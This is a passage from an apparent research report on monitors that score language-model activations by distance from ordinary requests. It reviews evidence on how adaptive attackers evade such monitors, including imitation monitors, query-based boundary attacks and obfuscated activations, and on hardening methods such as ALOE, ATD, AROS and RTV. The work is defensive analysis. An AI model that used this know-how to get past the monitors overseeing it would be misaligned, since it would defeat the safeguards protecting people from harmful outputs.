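Choosing the right directions is difficult without examples of what the monitor should detect. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) found in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that using unusual images to choose the directions raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average, but that the best directions for one kind of image could be worse for others.

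### What real activations change

The components of real activations are correlated and have unequal variances. But if the activations are Gaussian and the monitor has the correct covariance matrix, the squared Mahalanobis distance still follows the same chi-squared distribution, and the dilution is just as strong.

Unequal variances matter much more for Euclidean distance. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (Quemy, 2026) measured them in six language models. In the final layer of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, 2 of the 768 directions carry 90% of the variance, compared with 723 of 3,584 in the final layer of Qwen2.5-7B, a newer model. A Euclidean monitor on GPT-2 small's final layer would therefore depend almost entirely on those two directions.

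Those two directions have little effect on GPT-2's predictions. Quemy changed the model's final activations by 5% of their typical length and measured how much the next-token probabilities shifted. Changes along the eight directions with the most variance shifted them by 0.12 nats (a unit of difference between probability distributions), compared with 0.56 for random directions and 6.0 for eight directions chosen for their effect on the output. So a Euclidean monitor could easily miss a change that greatly alters the answer.

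Mahalanobis distance avoids this problem, which may partly explain why it far outperformed Euclidean distance in *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection* (2021).

*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) traces much of the concentration of variance in middle layers to extremely large activations at the first token. The variance may therefore be more evenly spread in the activations read by a monitor that uses only the last token.

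Quemy's results also suggest that an operator cannot safely discard most directions. The six models needed between 70% and 90% of them to predict text almost as well as before. Far fewer can be enough for a narrower task. For example, six coordinates in GPT-2's middle layer gave a fairly good estimate of how uncertain the model was about the next token. Information about harm might be similarly compact, but an operator would probably need harmful examples to find it.

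Scores for real requests can also vary more than the Gaussian calculation predicts. Ganguly and colleagues found that a text encoder's 1,024-number outputs closely matched the theory, but a language model's activations may behave differently. In the idealized case with 4,096 numbers, the standard deviation of the score is only about 2% of its mean. If it were 10%, the threshold would rise to about 5,050, and an activation 31 standard deviations from the mean in one direction could pass.

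A harmful input can also have more room to look normal when normal activations form separate clusters. *Rainproof* (2022) shows that the activations of translation models can form several clusters. Suppose two equally large clusters lie 20 units apart in some direction, each with a standard deviation of 1. The overall standard deviation in that direction is about 10, so a request 10 units from the centre of its own cluster is at most about two standard deviations from the overall mean.

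Other features of real activations help the monitor. A harmful request probably differs from ordinary ones in many directions, and each difference adds to the score. A shift of 2 standard deviations in each of 100 directions would add 400, well above the 215 available. An unusual request may also break the usual correlations. When Maciejewski and colleagues gave the ordinary points correlated numbers and the unusual points uncorrelated ones, the two groups became much easier to separate.

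### Why detecting attacks is nearly as hard as resisting them

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that, with unlimited computing time, noticing that someone has altered an input is nearly as hard as classifying the altered input correctly. Detectors and classifiers then differ only by a factor of two in the size of the changes they can withstand.

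The theorem concerns a classifier that can either label an input or reject it as suspicious. This detector is robust for an input $x$ up to a distance $\varepsilon$ if it labels $x$ correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within that distance. Tramèr uses it to build a classifier that never has to reject such inputs. Given an altered input $\hat{x}$ within $\varepsilon/2$ of $x$, the new classifier takes two steps:

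1. It runs the detector on $\hat{x}$ and uses the detector's label if there is one.
2. If the detector rejects $\hat{x}$, it searches all inputs within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for one that the detector accepts, and uses the label of that input.

The search always finds something, because the original $x$ is within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ and the detector accepts it. The search may find a different input $x'$, but this is still close enough to the original:

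$$d(x,x') \le d(x,\hat{x}) + d(\hat{x},x') \le \frac{\varepsilon}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon}{2} = \varepsilon$$

The detector never gives a wrong label within $\varepsilon$ of $x$, so the label of $x'$ must be right. A detector that withstands changes of 8/255 to each pixel value therefore yields a classifier that withstands changes of 4/255. By the same principle, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

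The classifier's search is far too slow for a deep neural network, including when the input is text. If a detector could withstand ten replaced tokens, the classifier would have to search every version of the request with up to five replaced tokens. With a vocabulary of 128,000, a 20-token request has about 5 × 10<sup>29</sup> versions with exactly five replacements. The theorem therefore gives no practical way to build a classifier, and it does not rule out a robust detector.

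Tramèr argues that the result is still informative because the construction needs no extra training data, and a lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does. A detector that performs extremely well would therefore imply a major advance in classification. Of 14 published image detectors, 12 had reported results that implied a classifier far better than any known. One was the Mahalanobis detector of Lee and colleagues, whose results implied an accuracy of at least 81% against changes of 10/255, while the best existing classifier reached 59%. Tramèr attributes such gaps mainly to tests that did not use adaptive attacks.

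The theorem implies less about harmful requests. It works with any measure of distance that satisfies the inequality above, including the number of replaced tokens, but it assumes the original label stays correct for every nearby version. That assumption can fail for requests, because replacing "bomb" with "bread" can turn a harmful question into a harmless one. An attacker can also rewrite a request completely, as long as the new version still gets the harmful answer, so a guarantee about small changes would not be enough.

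A distance monitor does not quite fit the theorem either, because it only passes or flags requests and does not choose labels for those it passes. The result is mainly a reason to doubt claims that a simple distance score withstands every small change to a request when far more complex classifiers cannot.

### When harmful and harmless requests are identical

Some harmful requests are impossible to detect from their text alone. A worried parent and a would-be poisoner might both ask which cleaning products produce toxic gas when mixed. If they use the same words in the same context, the model computes the same activations. Any detector or human reviewer that sees only the request must treat both alike.

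If all harmful requests had the same distribution as harmless ones, recall would equal the false positive rate at every threshold, and the AUROC would be 0.5. Usually the two overlap only in part. If $P(x)$ is the probability of request $x$ among harmless requests and $Q(x)$ is its probability among harmful ones, every detector satisfies

$$\text{recall} - \text{false positive rate} \le \frac{1}{2}\sum_x |Q(x)-P(x)|$$

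The right-hand side is the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

Suppose 30% of harmful requests follow the same distribution as harmless ones, and no harmless user would send the other 70%. The best possible detector catches all of the 70%. At a false positive rate of 1%, it also catches 1% of the rest, for a total recall of 70.3%.

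Activations cannot raise this limit, because the model computes them from the request, but they can lower it if the model discards a distinction that the request contains. In Li and colleagues' example, a classifier trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks gave dogs such cat-like activations that Mahalanobis distance barely beat chance at detecting the dogs. For language models, the proof by Nikolaou and colleagues suggests that the last token's activation still contains the whole request in principle, so much of the loss probably occurs when the monitor reduces that activation to one distance.

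Ganguly and colleagues prove that their measures can reveal a difference between safe and harmful prompts, for example when some harmful prompts lie outside the region safe ones occupy. But the proofs assume that such a difference exists. They also concern averages over many prompts, so they do not guarantee that the detector will catch a particular harmful prompt.

A distance monitor can fail even when another detector would succeed. Suppose one number describes each request. Its mean is 0 for both harmless and harmful requests, but its standard deviation is 1 for harmless requests and 0.1 for harmful ones. A good detector would flag values close to 0, but a distance monitor flags values far from 0, so it usually ranks harmless requests as more suspicious and has an AUROC of 0.06. A similar pattern may explain why simple distances often scored below 0.5 on collections of short, plainly worded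 harmful requests.

When a harmful request differs from a harmless one only in the sender's intent, the operator has to answer both, refuse both, or use information from outside the request, such as the sender's earlier messages.

### How the attacker's two goals can conflict

The attacker's two goals, a low score and a harmful answer, can conflict because the model computes the answer from its activations. If a harmful request had the same activations as a harmless one at every layer and position, the model would answer both the same way, and the attacker would not get a harmful answer. The attacker needs a request whose activations look normal where the monitor measures them but still lead to a harmful answer.

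In image classification, attackers could often both cause a misclassification and evade the monitor by copying an ordinary picture's activations. But a harmful answer from a language model may require activations that ordinary requests rarely produce.

The strength of the conflict depends partly on the distance measure. Quemy's experiment shows that a small change to GPT-2's final activations can greatly alter its predictions, which suggests that an attacker may not have to move the activations far. However, the activations vary little along most of the directions that matter for those predictions, so a change that barely affects the Euclidean score could raise the Mahalanobis score considerably.

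Monitoring more layers and positions should make the conflict stronger, because fewer activations remain free to differ from normal. But summing all the scores increases the dilution. With 32 layers of 4,096 numbers each, all treated as independent for simplicity, a departure of about 35 standard deviations in one direction of one layer could go undetected. If the operator instead gave each layer its own threshold and kept the overall false positive rate at about 1%, the limit would be about 18 standard deviations.

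How much looking normal conflicts with being harmful also depends on the request. The conflict may be strong for a jailbreak that relies on gibberish, but a fluent question about a dangerous chemical may need no disguise, because the model can answer it with much the same knowledge it uses for chemistry homework. If a poisoner asks the same question as a parent, there is no conflict at all, because the monitor receives the same input.

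Researchers can measure how much evading the monitor conflicts with obtaining harmful answers by comparing attack success rates with and without the monitor. Suppose an attacker obtains harmful answers in 80% of attempts on an unmonitored model. If 75% of attempts still succeed once the attacker has adapted to the monitor, the two goals hardly conflict. A fall to 5% would suggest a strong conflict, but it could also mean that the attack was poorly designed.

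## Whether monitors on language models share the weakness

Adaptive attackers got past nearly every image detector that researchers tested against them, including the Mahalanobis detectors that Borji attacked. Monitors on language models use the same formulas, but they share the weakness only if four premises hold:

1. The attacker can influence the activations that the monitor scores.
2. A request can have normal-looking activations and still obtain a harmful answer.
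3. The attacker can learn enough about the monitor to target it.
4. Retraining the monitor does not close the gap for good.

In most image experiments, the attacker controlled every pixel, needed only a wrong label, and usually knew the network's parameters. Someone who types a question into a chatbot has less precise control over the input, needs a useful answer, and may know very little about the system.

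### How much control the attacker has over the activations

The model computes its activations from the text of the request, which the sender chooses. The sender can therefore influence the activations, but perhaps not precisely enough to lower a distance score at will.

An image attacker can change a pixel value by 1/255 and combine thousands of such changes. Text can't be changed in such small steps. Replacing one token with another makes the activations jump, and gradients predict such jumps poorly because they describe the effect of very small changes. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe automated search over text as extremely inefficient and close to random. They note that automated attacks outperform people against image classifiers, but that the best attacks on language models often come from human experts. Automated methods also tend to produce gibberish, which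 a distance monitor might flag.

In other respects, a text attacker has more freedom than an image attacker. Researchers usually limit image attackers to tiny changes, because replacing a photograph of a cat with one of a dog and getting the label "dog" is not an attack. Rando and colleagues point out that jailbreaks have no such limit. A harmful answer is a failure whatever the request looked like, so the attacker can rewrite the request completely, lengthen it or spread it over several messages. When a model also accepts images, the attacker can both write anything and make fine adjustments to pixel values.

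Tests on small open models show that attackers with white-box access can evade activation monitors even when limited to text. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports attacks on HiddenDetect, a detector that compares a prompt's activations with a direction associated with refusal. The attacks both obtained a harmful answer and escaped detection in 78% of attempts on one model and 90% on another. JBShield, which also looks for particular directions in the activations, had a reported attack success rate of 0% in some settings, but an attack tailored to it in *Revisiting JBShield* succeeded 46% of the time on average. Neither detector measures distance from ordinary requests, but both results show that attackers can choose words that move activations where they want them.

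Such attacks take a lot of computation, which limits how much outside testing a monitor receives. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) notes that researchers broke more than 50 published defences in earlier adversarial research. It argues that this is unlikely to happen again with language models, because breaking a defence now takes much more time and money, and many researchers lack the resources or incentive to try. The absence of a published attack on a language-model monitor is therefore weaker evidence of security than it would be for an image detector.

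### Whether evasion spoils the answer

Someone who wants help with a weapon needs a correct and reasonably complete answer. If making the activations look normal also makes the model less competent, the monitor offers some protection even when it flags nothing.

In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much jailbreaks in general reduce the quality of answers, a loss they call the jailbreak tax. Because weapon instructions are hard to grade, they trained models to refuse harmless questions on subjects such as mathematics and biology, then used eight jailbreaks to get answers anyway. Every jailbreak got past the refusals in mathematics, but accuracy fell by up to 92%.

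Cunningham and colleagues found a similar effect with two attacks of a kind that had evaded an older version of Anthropic's classifiers. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with the other. With four options per question, guessing would score 25%. The first attack therefore left the model only slightly better than chance, while the second preserved about half of its advantage over guessing. This variation worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers can find methods that reduce accuracy less.

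Later results from Anthropic suggest that jailbroken models can keep most of their capabilities. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models and tested them on five sets of science questions, mostly in biology. Haiku 4.5, the least capable model, lost 33.1% of its normal accuracy on average. Opus 4.6, the most capable, lost 7.7% when it could reason at length before answering. Anthropic has since released stronger models, which would lose less if the trend continued.

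The loss also depended on the task. Across all the models, it averaged 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, which requires the most reasoning, and 12.0% on a set of biology questions that mostly test recall. In a preliminary experiment where the model carried out a task as an agent, the average loss was 40%, even with a version of Opus 4.6. An attacker who evades the monitor may therefore lose little when seeking a single fact, but much more when seeking a long piece of work.

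Making an attack harder to detect did not necessarily make the answers worse. The strongest attack that Zhu and colleagues tested got past Anthropic's deployed classifier 92% to 100% of the time and reduced accuracy by less than 5%. In a test with one of the models, versions of the attack with lower classifier scores harmed the answers no more than higher-scoring versions did. Zhu and colleagues therefore advise developers not to rely on jailbreaks making a model less capable.

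These figures describe the effort needed to get past refusals and trained classifiers, which may differ for a distance monitor. A text classifier can react to wording that the protected model largely ignores, so an attacker may be able to change that wording without affecting the answer. A distance monitor scores the activations from which the model computes its answer, which leaves the attacker less freedom. Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2026) found in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* that activation monitors, including distance detectors, are not robust to attackers who target them. Some designs hold up better than others, however, and evasion lowered the model's performance on a complex task.

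This supports the premise that a model can give harmful answers while its activations look normal, but it does not show how much quality an attacker would lose with a more capable model. Zhu and colleagues found that stronger models lose less accuracy partly because they understand disguised requests better. That ability would not necessarily help an attacker who also has to keep the activations close to normal.

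### What the attacker can learn about the monitor

A hosted model runs on the provider's computers, and its users see only the replies, not the activations or the monitor's score and threshold. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and compute its activations. Some companies also host open-weight models, and an attacker may then know the model but not the monitor.

An attacker in that position can build an imitation of the monitor. *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (Aremu, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) tested attackers who had the original open model and knew how the monitor worked, but never received a response from the monitor itself. The table gives the share of harmful answers that each monitor missed at a 1% false positive rate, before and after the attackers adapted their requests to an imitation.

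| Monitor | Not adapted | Adapted to an imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, a text classifier | 90% | 85% |
| Qwen3Guard, a text classifier | 88% | 79% |
| Probe on activations | 75% | 93% |
| Monitor with a secret key | 68% | 37% |

The probe did better than the text classifiers until the attackers adapted, and then did worse. The comparison is not quite even. To imitate the probe, the attackers trained another probe on the same kind of activations, and the two were very similar. They imitated both text classifiers with a smaller version of Qwen3Guard, and adapting to it did not help them. The monitor with a secret key resisted better because the attackers could not reproduce the key, but it was not tested against attackers who could query the deployed monitor or who knew the key.

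A standard distance monitor has no secret key. It is probably at least as easy to imitate as a probe, because an attacker can collect ordinary requests from public sources. Borji's image experiment suggests that keeping the reference set secret would protect the monitor very little once the attacker has the model.

An attacker without the model's parameters has to develop the attack on a different model and hope that it transfers. Aremu and colleagues took attacks developed on one open model and tried them on another that had no monitor. Between 12% and 32% of them, depending on the type of attack, still obtained a harmful answer. An attacker who also had to evade a monitor based on the second model's activations would presumably succeed less often.

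However, blocking requests gives a hosted model's users some information about the monitor. A single refusal does not show how close the request was to passing, but an attacker can send many requests. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) reports that an automated attack got past the strongest classifiers in industrial use by learning only whether each request was flagged. The attack set off many flags along the way, so the paper recommends monitoring patterns across requests.

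Those flags stand out less when the monitor has a higher false positive rate. Cunningham and colleagues found that their complete system flagged 0.05% of ordinary requests. At that rate, a user who sends 1,000 ordinary requests will cause half a flag on average. At a rate of 1%, the same user will cause ten. A distance monitor that often flags unusual but harmless requests would therefore make an attacker's search harder to notice, especially if the attacker spread it over several accounts.

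An operator can withhold this feedback by silently logging flagged requests instead of blocking them. The attacker then cannot tell which requests the monitor flagged, but the model still answers them. Silent logging helps only if the operator can act before an answer does harm, or if the attacker needs many answers.

Some requests pass a monitor even though the attacker has learned nothing about it. Kramár and colleagues tested a probe on requests for help with cyberattacks and compared it with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model that they instructed to classify the same requests. Each missed 8.6% of the plainly worded requests. After another model disguised the requests, the probe missed 42% and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%. A more elaborate process that gave the attacking model feedback on its attempts did not work significantly better than disguising each request once. A probe with a different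 design missed only 23% of the disguised requests.

An earlier workshop paper, *Activation Monitoring* (2024), found that simple monitors on activations withstood attacks better than text classifiers at every level of access. The later results show that this advantage is not general. Anthropic similarly cautioned that the probes in one of its own studies might do worse against someone who targeted them directly, because the people who wrote the attacks did not know about the probes and were attacking other models.

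### Whether retraining closes the gap

The image studies usually tested a finished detector. The provider of a hosted model can respond to a successful attack by retraining the monitor, changing its threshold or replacing it, and every user then faces the new version. This is an advantage over a detector that never changes, but its value depends on how long each improvement lasts.

Cunningham and colleagues tested four successive systems with red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. They tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

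| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and replies | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 |
| Activation probe, then probe and classifier together | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 |

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system and found only one high-risk vulnerability. This is good evidence that a hosted system containing an activation monitor can resist skilled people for a long time. But the last rate in the table is based on that single success. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, with a 12% chance of at most one. The questions and the payments to red-teamers also changed during the series, so the table does not establish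 that the final system was more robust than the first.

Each improvement left weaknesses that other attackers could find. Specialists working outside the main test found universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in an area, against the system with two classifiers in sequence, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. Four months after Cunningham and colleagues described the final system, Zhu and colleagues reported the automated attack that usually got past Anthropic's deployed classifier.

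Tests at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, show the same pattern. Davies (2025) reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months, but the institute eventually broke every system it tested. Davies attributes the improvement to work on safeguards rather than to more capable models. *Revisiting JBShield* reports that recalibrating JBShield with different numbers of examples also failed to stop the attack, because the weakness lay in the detector's design.

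A distance monitor has an additional problem. It is fitted only to ordinary requests, so its operator cannot add a successful attack to the training data, as the developer of a probe can. Refitting it to a new sample of ordinary requests would probably produce almost the same scores, and the same attack would pass.

The operator can still lower the threshold, which causes more false alarms, or move the monitor to another layer, where an attacker can learn to evade it too. Adding harmful examples, as Hua and colleagues did, would let the monitor learn from attacks but make it more like a classifier.

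Retraining can be worthwhile even if it never closes the gap permanently. An attack that took 30 hours to develop is less useful if the provider notices and blocks it within a day. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), which concerned its model Fable 5, says that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably not possible for any provider currently. The company tries to ensure that jailbreaks either unlock only a narrow range of capabilities or require a lot of resources to find, and it keeps customer data for 30 days to study and stop them. Anthropic also gave Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers a wider safety margin than those of earlier models, so they block more harmless requests.

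### Verdicts for each kind of access

Someone who runs an open-weight model privately does not need to evade a monitor, because they can run the model without one. They can also train the model further to remove its refusals. Davies reports that open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. According to the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones. A monitor on a hosted model can therefore keep a dangerous ability from the public only until an open-weight model has it too.

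For the other kinds of access, the evidence comes partly from distance monitors and partly from other detectors. The table separates measured results from what they suggest about a distance monitor.

| Attacker's access | Measured | Inferred for a distance monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the parameters of the model and the monitor | Targeted attacks defeat activation monitors, including distance detectors, though some designs hold up better | A new design is likely to fail unless it has passed strong tests of this kind |
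| Has the model's parameters but not the monitor's | Attackers who built an imitation evaded an ordinary probe 93% of the time | Evasion is probably about as easy, because ordinary requests are simple to collect |
| Uses a hosted model and can see which requests it blocks | An automated attack evaded a deployed classifier in 92% to 100% of cases, after setting off many flags | Evasion is probably possible, but the number of attempts needed is unknown |
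| Uses a hosted model that flags requests silently | A probe missed 42% of disguised requests whose wording was not adapted to it | Targeted evasion is harder, but some disguised requests will pass anyway |

The conclusion about white-box access is the best supported, because it rests partly on tests of distance detectors themselves, but it does not rule out better designs. In white-box tests by the monitors' developers, the best attack on one new Mahalanobis monitor succeeded only 7% of the time, and a nearest-neighbour monitor caught 85% of attacks.

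The conclusions about hosted models are less certain because the measurements come from probes and trained classifiers, not distance monitors. A distance monitor could be harder to evade, since the attacker cannot compute the activations and may have to accept a worse answer to keep them normal. It could also be easier to evade, since a fluent harmful request may already produce normal activations without any changes.

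## Making distance monitors harder to fool

Researchers have hardened these monitors in two main ways. For image models, they have mostly retrained the network so that small changes to the input no longer alter its output much. For language models, they have usually left the model unchanged and changed what the monitor measures, so that an attacker has to control many activations at once.

### Training on worst-case images

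Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, proposed a training method called ALOE. It uses ordinary images with class labels and outliers, which are unlabelled pictures from the web. For each image, the method searches for the small change that does the most damage, and then adjusts the network to do better on the altered image:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} -\log P_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)\Big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{u}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\log P_\theta(c\mid u+\delta)\Big]$$

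$\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, $x$ is an ordinary image with label $y$, $u$ is an outlier, and no pixel value changes by more than $\varepsilon$. The first term is large when the network assigns a low probability to the correct class of an altered ordinary image. The second term is smallest when the network assigns the same probability to all $K$ classes for an altered outlier, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this second term. After this training, a low maximum softmax probability marks an image as unusual.

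The table gives the average AUROC for separating CIFAR-10 images, which count as ordinary, from six collections of unfamiliar images. The attack changed each pixel value by at most 1/255. It made ordinary images look unfamiliar and unfamiliar images look ordinary.

| Detector | Before attack | After attack |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 0.885 | 0.325 |
| Trained with unaltered outliers | 0.985 | 0.251 |
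| Trained with altered ordinary images only | 0.872 | 0.667 |
| Trained with altered ordinary images and unaltered outliers | 0.978 | 0.784 |
| ALOE | 0.983 | 0.913 |

Training on outliers alone gave no protection, and altering both ordinary images and outliers during training worked best. ALOE, which does this, had an AUROC of 0.913 under attack but still missed many unfamiliar images. With a threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary images, it let through 5% of unfamiliar images before the attack and 54% after it. On CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes, its AUROC under attack was only 0.612.

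### What stronger tests found

Two years later, Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022), in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, argued that such results came from weak tests. Some researchers had allowed only tiny changes to the images, such as 1/255, although people still recognize the images after changes of 8/255. Others had attacked the classifier and assumed that this also tested the detector. For one such defence, the detector's AUROC was 0.813 after an attack on the classifier but 0.544 after an attack on the detector itself.

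Azizmalayeri and colleagues retested the earlier defences at 8/255, after retraining them for changes of that size. The table shows some of their AUROC results for CIFAR-10, including those for their own detector, ATD.

| Detector | No attack | Unusual images altered | Both kinds altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, Mahalanobis | 0.995 | 0.495 | 0.000 |
| ATOM | 0.983 | 0.447 | 0.067 |
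| ALOE, maximum softmax probability | 0.843 | 0.538 | 0.287 |
| ALOE, Mahalanobis | 0.827 | 0.479 | 0.132 |
| ATD | 0.943 | 0.862 | 0.693 |

ATOM resisted small pixel changes almost perfectly when Yoon and colleagues tested it, but here it performed worse than chance. Replacing ALOE's softmax score with Mahalanobis distance made ALOE weaker under attack.

The last column is the hardest test because the attacker can push both groups of scores in the wrong direction. That test matters for a self-driving car, where rejecting a tampered stop sign is as dangerous as accepting a strange object. For a monitor of harmful requests, the middle column is closer to the real problem, since ordinary users do not try to get flagged. ALOE did slightly better than chance in that column, which is still useless in practice.

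ATD has three parts. A network already trained on altered images turns each picture into activations. A generator produces artificial activations that might belong to unusual pictures, and a discriminator learns to tell ordinary activations from unusual ones. The discriminator trains on altered ordinary images, altered photographs of food and the generator's output. That output needs no altering, because the generator already learns to make it hard to recognize.

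The evidence for ATD is fairly good, because Azizmalayeri and colleagues attacked it with 100 steps per image, compared with ten for most of the other detectors. But when both kinds of image were altered, its AUROC on CIFAR-100 was 0.553, barely above chance.

Most of ATD's resistance depends on the network that supplies the activations. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues replaced it with a normally trained network, the AUROC with both kinds of input altered fell from 0.693 to 0.029. This is discouraging for language-model monitors, which take their activations from the model they protect. To copy ATD's approach, a developer would probably have to train the language model itself on worst-case requests. It is also unclear which requests to include, since a text attacker is not limited to small changes.

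### Stability and guarantees

A newer image detector, AROS, goes further in the same direction. Mirzaei and Mathis (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings*, treat the later part of the network as a process in which an activation $z$ moves over time according to

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = h(z)$$

AROS trains $h$ so that the activations of ordinary and unusual images settle at separate resting points, where $h(z)=0$. If an attacker pushes an activation slightly off course, it should drift back to the right resting point. AROS needs no outlier images because it fits a Gaussian to the activations of each ordinary class and draws artificial outliers from the regions where those Gaussians have very low probability.

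With CIFAR-10 as the ordinary images and CIFAR-100 as the unusual ones, AROS raised the AUROC under attack from 0.378 to 0.801. With the roles reversed, the AUROC rose from 0.290 to 0.670. No other detector in the comparison beat chance at an attack strength of 8/255.

The mathematics behind AROS does not guarantee this performance. A resting point is stable if, for every distance $a$, there is some distance $b$ such that activations starting within $b$ of the point always stay within $a$ of it. This definition sets no minimum for $b$, so an image change of 8/255 may move the activation farther than $b$. The evidence for AROS therefore comes from attacks that failed, and a better attack could still succeed.

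A certified bound removes this doubt. It proves that no allowed change can bring an unusual input's score down to the threshold:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} s(x+\delta) > \tau$$

The lowest score an attack finds is only an upper bound on the minimum score, while a certificate gives a lower bound. Chen and colleagues cite 2020 work by Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein on certified detection of unusual images.

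Developers can calculate such a bound by following ranges of values through the network instead of single numbers, but the ranges become too wide. Suppose a pixel value $x$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6, one unit computes $3x$, another computes $2x$, and a third subtracts the second result from the first. The true answer is $x$, so it lies between 0.4 and 0.6. But a calculation that tracks only the ranges subtracts a value between 0.8 and 1.2 from a value between 1.2 and 1.8, which gives a range of 0 to 1. This range is five times too wide after one subtraction, and a deep network has many more. Developers can train a network to keep the ranges narrow, but this restricts what it can compute and usually makes it less accurate.

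A guarantee about small changes is not enough for text. *Revisiting JBShield* mentions erase-and-check, a certified defence that examines every substring of the request. If it flags a harmful request on its own, it will also flag that request with any text added before or after it, because the original is still one of the substrings. But the guarantee does not cover reworded requests.

Erase-and-check also takes a lot of computation, because a request of 100 tokens has 5,050 unbroken substrings and each needs its own check. False alarms add up too. If each check had a false positive rate of only 0.01% and the checks were independent, the defence would flag about 40% of harmless 100-token requests. Real substrings overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but a distance monitor might still raise many false alarms because many fragments of ordinary sentences look unusual.

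### A fingerprint across layers

Language-model researchers have had more success changing what the monitor measures. Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV) was a response to the failure of JBShield, which looks for two directions in a model's activations. One direction separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, and the other separates jailbreaks from plain harmful prompts. JBShield measures each direction at a single layer and flags a prompt only if both scores are high, so an attacker can evade it by lowering either score.

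Derya and Sunar attacked JBShield with full knowledge of how it worked and obtained harmful answers in up to 53.4% of cases. When JBShield detects a jailbreak, it can also adjust the model's activations to make a refusal more likely. With this feature on, the attack still succeeded in up to 30.7% of cases.

RTV, their replacement, starts from the refusal direction, which is the difference between a model's average activations for harmful and harmless prompts. At layer $l$ and token position $p$, it computes the cosine similarity between this direction $r_l$ and the activation $h_{l,p}$:

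$$F_{l,p} = \frac{r_l \cdot h_{l,p}}{\|r_l\|\,\|h_{l,p}\|}$$

The result is 1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. RTV does this at three layers (18, 25 and 32) for each of the last five tokens, so every prompt gets a fingerprint of fifteen numbers. It then measures the Mahalanobis distance, without squaring it, from this fingerprint to the average harmless fingerprint ($d_+$) and to the average harmful one ($d_-$). The score is the smaller of the two:

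$$M = \min(d_+, d_-)$$

A plain harmful request has a high $d_+$ but a low $d_-$, so RTV lets it through and relies on the model to refuse it. RTV flags only prompts that resemble neither group, which is often true of manipulated prompts. In the tests, the median score was 2.7 for both harmless and plain harmful prompts, and 7.1 for the attacks that had broken JBShield.

This division of labour works only if the model refuses plain harmful requests, but the models Mishra and colleagues tested often failed to refuse milder-sounding ones. If such a request has a fingerprint close to either average, neither the model nor RTV will stop it.

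Using only fifteen numbers makes a strong signal harder to hide than it would be among thousands, as the earlier dilution example showed. It also makes the covariance matrix much easier to estimate, since the matrix has 120 distinct entries instead of about 8.4 million for a full activation of 4,096 numbers. Twenty harmless and twenty harmful prompts were enough for RTV to detect at least 97% of the attacks that had broken JBShield. With ten of each, the estimate became unreliable and detection fell to 79%.

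RTV needs no examples of jailbreaks, whereas JBShield needs 30 of each type and works only if the jailbreak's type is known. The table shows the percentage of jailbreaks each detected on Meta's Llama-3-8B. RTV's threshold was meant to flag 5% of harmless and plain harmful prompts.

| Jailbreak | JBShield | RTV |
|---|---|---|
| Attack tailored to JBShield | about 0 | 100 |
| Request encoded in Base64 | 97 | 100 |
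| Request translated into Zulu | 99 | 100 |
| GCG, which adds text chosen by a computer search | 98 | 88 |
| AutoDAN, which searches for readable prompts | 97 | 72 |
| PAIR, in which another language model rewrites the request fluently | 77 | 58 |

RTV detected all 164 tailored attacks, but only 81% of them when the false positive rate was limited to 1%. It did worst on fluent prompts, whose fingerprints lie close to those of harmless requests. The harmless test prompts came from the same collection of everyday instructions as the reference examples, so the false positive rate could be higher for unusual but harmless requests.

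### How much the 7% figure shows

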